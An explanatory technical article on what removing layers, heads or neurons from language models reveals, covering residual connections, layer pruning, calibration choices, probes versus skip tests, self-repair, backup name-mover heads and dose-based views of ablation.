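Researchers can usually remove one layer from the middle of a large language model without retraining it, and the model will still predict mostly the same words. The removed layer may still have been doing something, because residual connections make networks tolerant of missing layers in general, and the measured damage depends on the task, the scoring and what else is missing. Even zero damage has at least four possible explanations.

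### Why a network can run with a layer missing

In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so skipping a layer gives the next one a kind of vector it never received in training. A transformer layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so skipping it leaves much of what the next layer needs.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write this out for two layers, i and then j. If g_i(h) is everything that layer i adds when it receives the vector h, the two layers together turn h into

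h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

Without layer i, the result is h + g_j(h). The skip therefore costs two things:

- g_i(h), which layer i wrote itself
- g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h), the difference that layer i made to layer j's output

Skipping layer i leaves the original h in the sum, along with whatever layer j can compute without layer i. If the layers were linear, expanding the sum for n layers would give 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset of layers that a signal could pass through. Skipping one layer would remove half of these terms and leave the rest unchanged. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted and reordered layers in image classifiers with residual connections, and described the networks in roughly this way, as ensembles of many shallower ones. Real layers are not linear, so skipping one also changes the terms that remain.

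In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran similar experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia language models. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models' most likely next token stayed the same 72–95% of the time. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

The first layer was an exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions across a great many tokens, giving each a low probability. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the input embedding, so later layers can't process the residual stream properly without it.

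GPT-2 tolerated these changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is partly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If so, whether skipping a layer does harm may depend as much on how the network was trained as on the layer itself.

### Skipping layers of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured what depends on each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 80 layers. They used ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems in words. For each layer s, they ran a problem normally, ran it again with layer s skipped, and compared what every later layer added to the stream in the two runs. If c is a later layer's normal contribution and c′ is its contribution after the skip, the measure is

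relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

A value of 0 means the later layer's contribution did not change, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the contribution itself. The researchers also recorded how much skipping the layer changed the model's output probabilities.

A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. This shows whether the model uses the layer's output at earlier positions when it processes later tokens.

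| What they measured | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of later layers, all positions | Large effect | Small effect |
| Predictions, all positions | Large effect | Similar effect |
| Contributions of later layers, future positions only | Large effect | Almost none, except for a few layers at the top |
| Predictions, future positions only | Large effect | Much smaller effect |

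Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on later layers or future tokens, but it affects the current prediction as much as skipping an early layer does. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers each refine the current prediction and hardly build on one another. Logit lens results support this, because intermediate predictions start to converge on the final one at about the depth where the effect on future tokens fades.

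Some of the decline is unavoidable. One position can affect another only through attention in a later layer, so nothing the last layer writes can reach a future position. But layer 41 has 39 layers after it, so the architecture doesn't explain why the effect drops so sharply near the middle.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect across positions and problems to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. The small effects are more convincing as a result, since even the largest case was small. But a single sensitive token in ten problems could be responsible for a late layer's score, so the description "as important" is less convincing.

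The text was also the same in both runs. When a model generates its own answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next one. A late layer that changes a single digit can then change the rest of the solution, even if the layer has no influence on future tokens inside the network.

The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers again had little effect on future predictions, but the early layers hardly built on each other. They seemed to accumulate information that the model started to combine only around layer 40.

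### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Csordás and colleagues mention an earlier study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger effect on maths. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by calculating the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and picking the highest, so the right answer only has to beat a few alternatives. When the model has to write the answer, it must rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, many times in a row.

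A good score on single tokens with a layer skipped is weak evidence about long answers, because small errors can add up quickly. Suppose skipping the layer leaves each predicted token unchanged 95% of the time, and changes are independent. A 100-token answer would then be unchanged with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This overstates the damage, since many changes would be harmless rewordings.

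Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared the scoring methods on the same questions. They removed half of the individual weights from Qwen3-8B rather than whole layers, so their results are evidence only about the scoring methods. The model lost 21% of the accuracy it could lose when it had to write the answer, 10% when it wrote the answer after seeing four candidates, and 5% when they compared the candidates' probabilities.

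In many cases the right answer had dropped only a few places in the model's ranking. Among questions that the damaged model could still answer by multiple choice but not in writing, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. When Wen and colleagues drew ten random answers per question and checked whether any was right, the damage lowered the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points when they checked only the model's most likely answer. Some of the written errors are also debatable. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the damaged one answered "the 15th century", which is less precise but not clearly wrong.

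The effect of skipping a layer also depends on what the network is asked to write. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers caused sharp drops in maths and programming performance, but removing most layers, one at a time, left summaries of news articles about as good. Summaries are also long written answers, so length can't explain the difference.

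They then gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still caused substantial drops in performance, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic, not just its ability to write a long solution without a mistake.

A task score can also fail to reflect damage from a skipped layer. With layer 24 removed, Mistral-7B kept its accuracy scores but kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

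### Calibration and the choice of layers

Layer pruning makes a model smaller by removing some of its layers. Engineers usually choose which layers to remove by scoring candidates on a small calibration set. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring each removal by perplexity on web text with scoring it by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right answer to commonsense questions.

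Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after removing nine of its 36 layers, using the simplest method of selection:

| How they chose the layers | Average perplexity on three text collections | Average accuracy on six tests |
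|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Preference for right answers to commonsense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The tests offer a fixed set of answers, and guessing would score about 37.5%. Accuracy is almost the same whichever of the two sets of nine layers is skipped. Perplexity shows a much larger difference: skipping one set damages the model but leaves it able to predict text, while skipping the other makes it nearly useless for writing.

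Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a layer is redundant depends on the calibration as well as the model. Their results support this, but they changed the data and the scoring rule together, so the effect can't be attributed to the data alone. Changing the calibration moved average accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points, compared with up to 7.5 for changing the search method.

Other selection methods look for layers that resemble each other, on the theory that a network doesn't need both. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, shows that two natural tests of resemblance can disagree. In a replacement test, the researcher copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so one layer runs twice and the other doesn't run at all. In a swap test, the two layers trade places, so both still run once. Either way, the score is how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Garcia then removed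 the layers that each test picked out:

| Model | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity, chosen by replacement | Chosen by swapping | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 11.2% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 48.1% | 10.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, the replacement test did worse than a random choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, both tests clearly beat a random choice of one layer, but with three layers they were barely better than random. (Each random figure comes from one draw, so the comparison is rough. The 10.2% also comes from a version that confined the search to a promising group of layers, and without that restriction the figure was 15.3%.)

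Replacing one layer with another, or swapping two layers, doesn't measure the same thing as skipping a layer. Suppose the network needs a total of 2 in some slot, and two identical layers each add 1. Replacing one with the other or swapping them changes nothing, but skipping either one leaves the total at 1, so both are necessary even though they are identical.

Similarity between activations has the same weakness. Kim and Lim removed pairs of neighbouring layers from Amber-7B, a language model. Its perplexity rose from 11.0 to 55.7 when they removed the pair with the most similar activations, but only to 26.9 when they removed the pair with the least similar activations. In the Pythia models, similarity was a much better guide to the effect of removing layers.

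### Removing layers singly and together

If several layers are each harmless to skip, it doesn't follow that the network can do without all of them. Garcia removed layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium, first one at a time and then together:

| Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 15 | 5.4% |
| 13 | 6.5% |
| 5 and 15 | 11.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% |

The three separate rises add up to 17.0%, less than the joint rise of 22.3%. Part of the gap arises because perplexity is exponential in the loss, so the effects of independent removals multiply and would produce a joint rise of 18.0%. The remaining 4.3 points suggest that each removal makes the others more damaging.

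Removing several layers together can do far more damage in one part of a network than in another. Kim and Lim found that removing layers 26 to 29 from Pythia-6.9B raised its perplexity from 19.3 to 38.8, while removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to 8,146.

Kim and Lim also isolated what layers compute only in combination. For two layers, this is the difference that the first makes to the second's output, as in the expansion above. For three layers, they took the change to the stream from running all three, subtracted the changes from each pair, and added back the changes from each layer alone. What remains can't be attributed to any smaller group. They subtracted this remainder from the stream during a normal run and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length.

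Subtracting the remainder raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for a random vector. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05. A random vector is a weak control, because a trained network is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that layers work almost independently, and they show why skipping layers one at a time gives an incomplete account of a network.

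A layer that interacts weakly with other layers isn't necessarily safe to remove either. As Kim and Lim note, it can have little effect on what other layers do and still contribute a great deal by itself.

### Skipping a layer and then retraining

Researchers who prune layers often fine-tune the smaller model afterwards, so its final score also reflects what the remaining layers learn then. A skip test involves no retraining, so it measures only what the existing weights can do without the layer.

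Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then retrained all the remaining weights on solutions that the intact model had written for the training problems, and accuracy recovered to 51.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B, which originally scored 46.1%, recovered to only 11.3%.

The original network could solve almost none of the problems without the missing layers, so the 51.5% doesn't mean that those layers had contributed only the other 27.8 points. The 0.9% is also poor evidence that the missing layers contained the model's knowledge of maths, because the other layers may have held most of it in pieces that no longer worked together. Incomplete recovery doesn't prove that the missing layers are irreplaceable, and Shrestha and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish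 that recovery is impossible.

Fine-tuning can also improve a score for reasons unrelated to the missing layer, for example by making the model more familiar with the test's style. Researchers can control for this by fine-tuning the intact model in the same way and comparing the two. After allowing for this effect, Garcia found that a short round of fine-tuning removed 48–60% of the perplexity increase caused by pruning Qwen3-8B.

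Changing the prompt can sometimes restore much of a damaged model's performance. When Wen and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the gap between the intact and damaged models on Swahili questions shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5. No weights changed, so the damaged model cannot have relearned the answers. Its weights must still have held much of what it seemed to have lost, although the example may also have helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

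### Probes and skips on the same layers

In *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) ran both probes and skip tests on each of three networks: TabPFN v1, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. These networks receive table rows with known labels, such as bank customers marked as having left or stayed, and predict the label of a new row without changing their weights.

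For the probes, Balef and colleagues took rows whose labels the network had not seen and trained a logistic regression on each layer's activations to predict the label. They also tested each probe on the other layers' activations. For the skip tests, they left out one layer at a time. They averaged all results over 15 tasks.

| | TabPFN v1 and TabICL | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained at one layer, tested at a later one | Works well | Works well |
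| Probe trained at one layer, tested at an earlier one | Works less well, mainly in v1's early layers | Works much less well |
| Skipping early layers | Most harmful | Harmful |
| Skipping middle layers | Less harmful | Several are essential |
| Skipping final layers | Almost harmless | Less clear-cut |
| Sending a middle layer's activation straight to the output stage | Moderate loss | Fails unless the output stage is retrained |

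In TabPFN v1, the two tests give consistent results. Beyond the early layers, a probe trained at one layer also works at the others, so the label seems to stay in much the same form. Skipping the late layers reduces performance only slightly.

TabPFN v2 shows why probes and skip tests can't substitute for each other. A probe trained at one layer still works at later layers, so the information it detects survives later processing in a similar form. Several of the layers in between are nevertheless essential, and swapping middle layers also does a lot of damage, which the probe result alone wouldn't reveal. Balef and colleagues suggest that these layers share a way of representing information but carry out different operations on it.

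The last row helps explain the difference. A newly trained output stage can make good predictions from a middle layer of TabPFN v2, but the network's own output stage can't. Some of the essential layers may therefore be converting information that is already readable into the form the output stage needs. A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect this conversion, because the researcher has trained the probe to read the information without it.

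These averages come from one split of the data, with one copy of each network, and Balef and colleagues found that the effects varied between tasks. The comparison shows that the tests can give conflicting results for the same layers, but not how often this happens.

### Four explanations for a harmless skip

Suppose that skipping layer L really does leave performance on a task unchanged. There are four main explanations:

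- **Nothing to contribute.** L adds nothing that the network uses for this task.
- **Already present.** The stream that reaches L already contains what L adds, in a form that the network can use.
- **Duplication.** A later layer adds the same thing whether or not L runs.
- **Compensation.** A later layer adds the missing information only when L fails to.

A small network shows how to tell them apart. One slot of the stream contains p when it reaches L. Layer L adds a, a later layer M adds m, and the answer is the sign of p + a + m, with a coin toss if the sum is zero. The label y is +1 or −1 equally often. The four versions of the network below all have perfect accuracy, and all keep it when we skip L alone or M alone. The last three columns show their accuracy in further tests:

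| Explanation | p | a | m | Give a its value for the opposite label | Skip L, hold m at its original value | Skip L and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to contribute | y | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Already present | y | y | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplication | 0 | y | y | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Compensation | 0 | y | y − a | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each row has a different pattern, so the three tests together identify the explanation. When the information is already present or duplicated, skipping L leaves the correct value in place, but a wrong value from L cancels it and does damage. When M compensates for L, as component B did in the earlier network, damage appears only if M can't react. Skipping both L and M distinguishes duplicated information from information that was already present.

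To show that a layer in a real model contributes nothing to a task, a researcher needs both kinds of swap, one with later layers allowed to change in response and one with them held fixed. Even then, the result applies only to that task. Many of the layers that Shrestha and colleagues could remove without harming summaries may be essential for arithmetic.

A probe on the stream before L is not enough to show that the information was already present, because it can succeed even when the network's own later layers can't use what it reads, as in TabPFN v2. A stricter test sends the stream from before L directly to the model's own output stage, without retraining it. If the answer is already right, the information was there in a usable form. If it is wrong, the test is inconclusive, because later layers might have been able to use the information even though the output stage could not.

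Duplication is hard to establish because the researcher has to find the duplicate. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) looked for substitutes within single layers of image classifiers. They removed one channel, a unit that computes one feature across the image, and rebuilt its output from the eight other channels in the layer that predicted it best. When the removal did noticeable damage, the rebuilt output reversed a median of 68.7% of it. How closely the other channels could reproduce a channel predicted this recovery better than how much information the channel carried about the right answer.

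This shows that other channels contained much of the missing information. But the removal did damage until Safaai and colleagues supplied the substitute, so the network wasn't fully using that information by itself. So a component can be replaceable even when the network has no working duplicate of it.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) report a related result for attention heads in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. Adding noise to the heads whose activity overlapped most with other heads' activity harmed maths performance least. But they measured overlap from the size of each head's output over time, and two heads can be active together without producing the same output.

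To look for compensation, a researcher can first use Csordás and colleagues' measure to find the later layers whose contributions change most when L is skipped. These layers are only candidates, because a layer's contribution may change because it is making up for the loss or because the loss has disrupted it. To find out which, the researcher can hold that layer's output at its original value while L is still skipped. If performance gets worse, the change was helping, and if it improves, the change was part of the damage.

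The joint removals in GPT-2 Medium can't show which explanation applies. If removing layers together reduced performance more than the separate removals did, that would fit duplication or compensation, but it would also fit a network that still works after one disturbance and fails after several. A real layer also writes thousands of numbers at every position, so more than one explanation can hold at once. Some of what it adds may be useless for the task, some already present and some replaced by later layers.

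## Why can removing a working component do little damage?

Researchers sometimes remove a component that is clearly doing something and find that the output hardly changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across an example by accident. They were studying how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the right one. This margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

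### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a direct effect on the margin. Three heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and lower its logit.

They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name it is. They had also tried replacing the outputs with zeros, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

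Removing the name movers reduced the margin by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated their search and found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the rest, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the wrong name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

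Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model trained without dropout. This shows that compensation can arise without dropout. They say the result disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have contributed to the compensation in GPT-2.

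One study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball), to measure each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. It calculated the direct effect by applying the unembedding, the model's final output matrix, to the layer's output, and the total effect by resample ablation with 15 replacement prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

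The difference between the two has a simple form, because the final logit is a sum of contributions from all layers (as long as the normalisation before the unembedding stays fixed). Let d(l) be the direct contribution of layer l in the normal run, and d′(l) its contribution after the ablation of layer k. Layers before k don't change, so

total effect = [d′(k) − d(k)] + Σ [d′(l) − d(l)], summed over everything after k

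The bracket before the sum is close to −d(k), because the layer's output on an unrelated prompt contributes almost nothing to this answer. The sum is the compensatory effect, which is zero if nothing downstream changes in response.

Suppose layer k normally adds 2 to the logit. When we ablate it, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and a late MLP's rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which offsets 70% of the lost contribution, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

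McGrath and colleagues also found roughly this in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth. It followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Ablating early layers does a lot of harm, but they have almost no direct effect to compensate for. The last layers have few components after them that could compensate.

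The two changes in the example are of different kinds. In the first, a later attention layer may contribute more after an earlier one is removed. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. In the second, late MLPs suppress the top answer less. Many of them normally lower that answer's logit, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer is missing, even though no component has taken over that layer's role.

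Relaxation becomes more important with depth. By layer 22 the MLPs' response predicts the compensation better than the attention layers' response, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLPs. So the layer with the most regular compensation is a poor example of one component replacing the function of another.

How to interpret a small total effect depends on how the network compensates for the removed layer. If another component takes over, the removed layer may have been supplying the whole signal. If a component that had been suppressing the layer's signal now suppresses less, much of that signal never reached the output, so the direct effect overstates the difference the layer makes and the total effect is closer to its net contribution.

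### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

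Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but for a single head the amount varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens there was hardly any, while on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had been helping raised the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

They found one cause that involves no attention head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else reacts, the change in the logit is

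(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they call the figure a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

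Some of the remaining repair comes from components that normally suppress the removed component's effect and do so less once it is gone. A few neurons often did much of the repair in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

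Researchers have proposed different reasons why a trained network reacts to damage that doesn't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the answer built up so far in the residual stream. If an early head fails to do a job, the cue for that job stays in the stream, so a later head that can do the job can still respond to it.

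One of their experiments fits this idea. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started to copy names. But heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue a repeated pattern, don't seem to have such backups, which fits the idea less well.

### Where an ablation lands on the dose scale

All of these experiments compare a component's behaviour before and after an ablation. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish a component that switches on from one whose response changes steadily with its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no component switches on. They say the components that seem to compensate already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and the ablation releases that opposition.

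Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

They then changed the core's activation by degrees. Let m be the midpoint between the core's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Setting the core to a value v gives a dose of

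λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the core its partner's value. Every common ablation corresponds to some dose. To take invented numbers, suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m is 2:

| What replaces the activation | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
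|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| An average over some dataset | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| The value from another true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| The value from another false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation gives later layers a stronger "false" signal for both statements than a false statement normally produces, so it does not remove the signal here. Replacing the value with its average comes closer to removing the signal but leaves some of it. Resampling either changes nothing or swaps the signal completely, depending on which input supplies the value.

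In the real models, average values gave a dose near 0 overall, but the dose on single pairs was as large as 5.1, because the formula divides by Δ, which is very small for some pairs. This variation may also explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since their method drew replacements at random. Nobody has tested this on ordinary text, where a head's output rarely has two natural opposites.

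*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces a component's output with the constant that damages performance least. Any extra damage from random replacements must then come from misleading information in the replacements, not from the loss of the component. However, this method doesn't stop later components from reacting to the replacement.

### The case that nothing switches on

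To see how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of one downstream unit at a time. They swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core changed to a matching dose in both runs, and recorded how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank. A positive E means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they found approximately a straight line:

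E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no difference between the statements, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has own = −1.78 and γ = −1.16 on true statements. Its contribution is −1.78 − 1.16 = −2.94 in the intact model, where λ = +1, −1.78 when the core's signal is removed, and −0.62 at λ = −1. The contribution pushes against the right answer in all three cases. Removing the core's signal only weakens that push, but a researcher who recorded the rise of 1.16 might well describe it as compensation.

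A unit can also write 0 in ordinary runs without being switched off. Component B in the earlier network has a steady response of this kind. It writes y − a, which is 0 in an ordinary run only because y and a are equal.

Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. The slopes of the other 13 were either close to zero or just short of statistical significance. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, typically with errors of about 9% of a unit's range.

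The ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about language models in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, such as "lie" or "sure", and another selection might have given a different ratio. They also studied only one task and read the answer at only one position. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits them.

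Averaging weakens the straight line as evidence against switching. Each point is an average over about 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that respond only after an ablation. They also report that joining neighbouring measurements predicted the results at intermediate doses better than their line did, so the true curves bend slightly. Plotting individual pairs would test for switching more directly.

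The account does well on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had chosen the task and named the heads. Ahmad and colleagues treated two of the three name movers as the core and tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The five backup heads that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, which sum to about −0.31. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

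So most of the response in this experiment came from a suppressor. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found the likely reason. The negative heads attend to a name that earlier heads are promoting and lower its logit. When the paper replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers, they stopped attending more to the right name than to the wrong one, so they no longer singled it out for suppression.

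### Two measurements of the backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the backup heads a larger role. On its prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the model's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads therefore already contributed in the intact model, but they contributed about three times as much without the name movers.

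Gong and colleagues report the backup heads' direct effect, which is what they write to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues report the total effect, which is how much the output changes when they swap a head and let later components react. If a backup head promotes a name and a later negative head suppresses that name, the backup head has a large direct effect and a small total effect. The studies also removed different heads and used different replacement values, so the choice of measure can explain only part of the difference in their results.

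Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues agree that the rescaling of the stream is not the main cause. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factor at its original value, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much as it did when the factor could change. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's estimate was much higher, but their ablations removed a head's signal and shortened the stream. A swap instead replaces the signal with an opposite one and need not change the stream's length.

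### Duplicates, compensation and relearning

The duplicates described for skipped layers don't change when a component is removed. If two heads each add 1 to the margin, removing one leaves the answer right but lowers the margin by that head's full direct effect, so the compensatory effect is zero. Such a duplicate can therefore keep accuracy from falling, but it can't explain why the total effects on the logit were smaller than the direct effects in Chinchilla 7B, because that requires something downstream to change.

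Philosophers of causation make a similar distinction. Mueller describes duplicates as overdetermination, where several causes are present and each would be enough to produce the effect. Backup heads are a case of preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. Mueller argues that preemption is easier to discover. A researcher can remove the components known to matter and look for others that start to matter. With duplicates, there may be no known component to start from, so the researcher has to search through sets of components.

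Relearning changes the network's weights, as retraining after layer pruning does, whereas compensation happens within a single run with the weights unchanged. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) took language models that pick out names of people and places in text, removed important neurons, and studied how the models regained their performance. After retraining, individual neurons responded to a mixture of old and new concepts.

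### Holding the backup still or removing it too

A researcher who suspects compensation can remove the main component and hold the suspected backup at the output it had in the intact run. Any further damage measures how much the backup's *reaction* was helping:

repair by u = performance without S − performance without S, with u held

Here S is the main component or set of components and u is the suspected backup. Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the heads' direct contribution, presumably because other parts of the network, such as the negative heads, reacted in turn. To exclude every reaction, a researcher has to hold everything downstream fixed, which gives the direct effect.

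The alternative is to remove the backup as well. This removes both what the backup did in the intact model and its response to the first removal, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show that it is a backup. It helps to compare the damage from removing both components with the total damage from removing each separately. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added up.

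Both tests require the researcher to know where the backup is. Gong and colleagues prove that examining each component of the intact model separately cannot always reveal this, because a dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations and gradient, and removing either one can have no effect. Their method measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main component present and again with it gone, then ranks the candidates by how much that effect grows.

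The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the 94% to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

The results were weaker outside this well-studied case. In 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads, the ranking agreed with the measured repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to specify the main component first. It then takes a few runs per candidate, far fewer than searching every possible combination.

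Wang and colleagues had built a similar idea into their test of a circuit, a set of components that is supposed to explain a behaviour. They required a circuit to respond to removals as the whole model does. A circuit that leaves out the backups fails when the name movers are removed, while the whole model still works. Their own 26-head circuit passed when they removed one type of head at a time. But when they deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, compared with a normal margin of 3.56.

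Most components of a circuit will still show up in ordinary ablations. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a component whose effect shrinks by 70% may stand out. Ablations are more likely to miss borderline components and components on narrow tasks where the repair happens to be nearly complete.

### Having an effect and being needed

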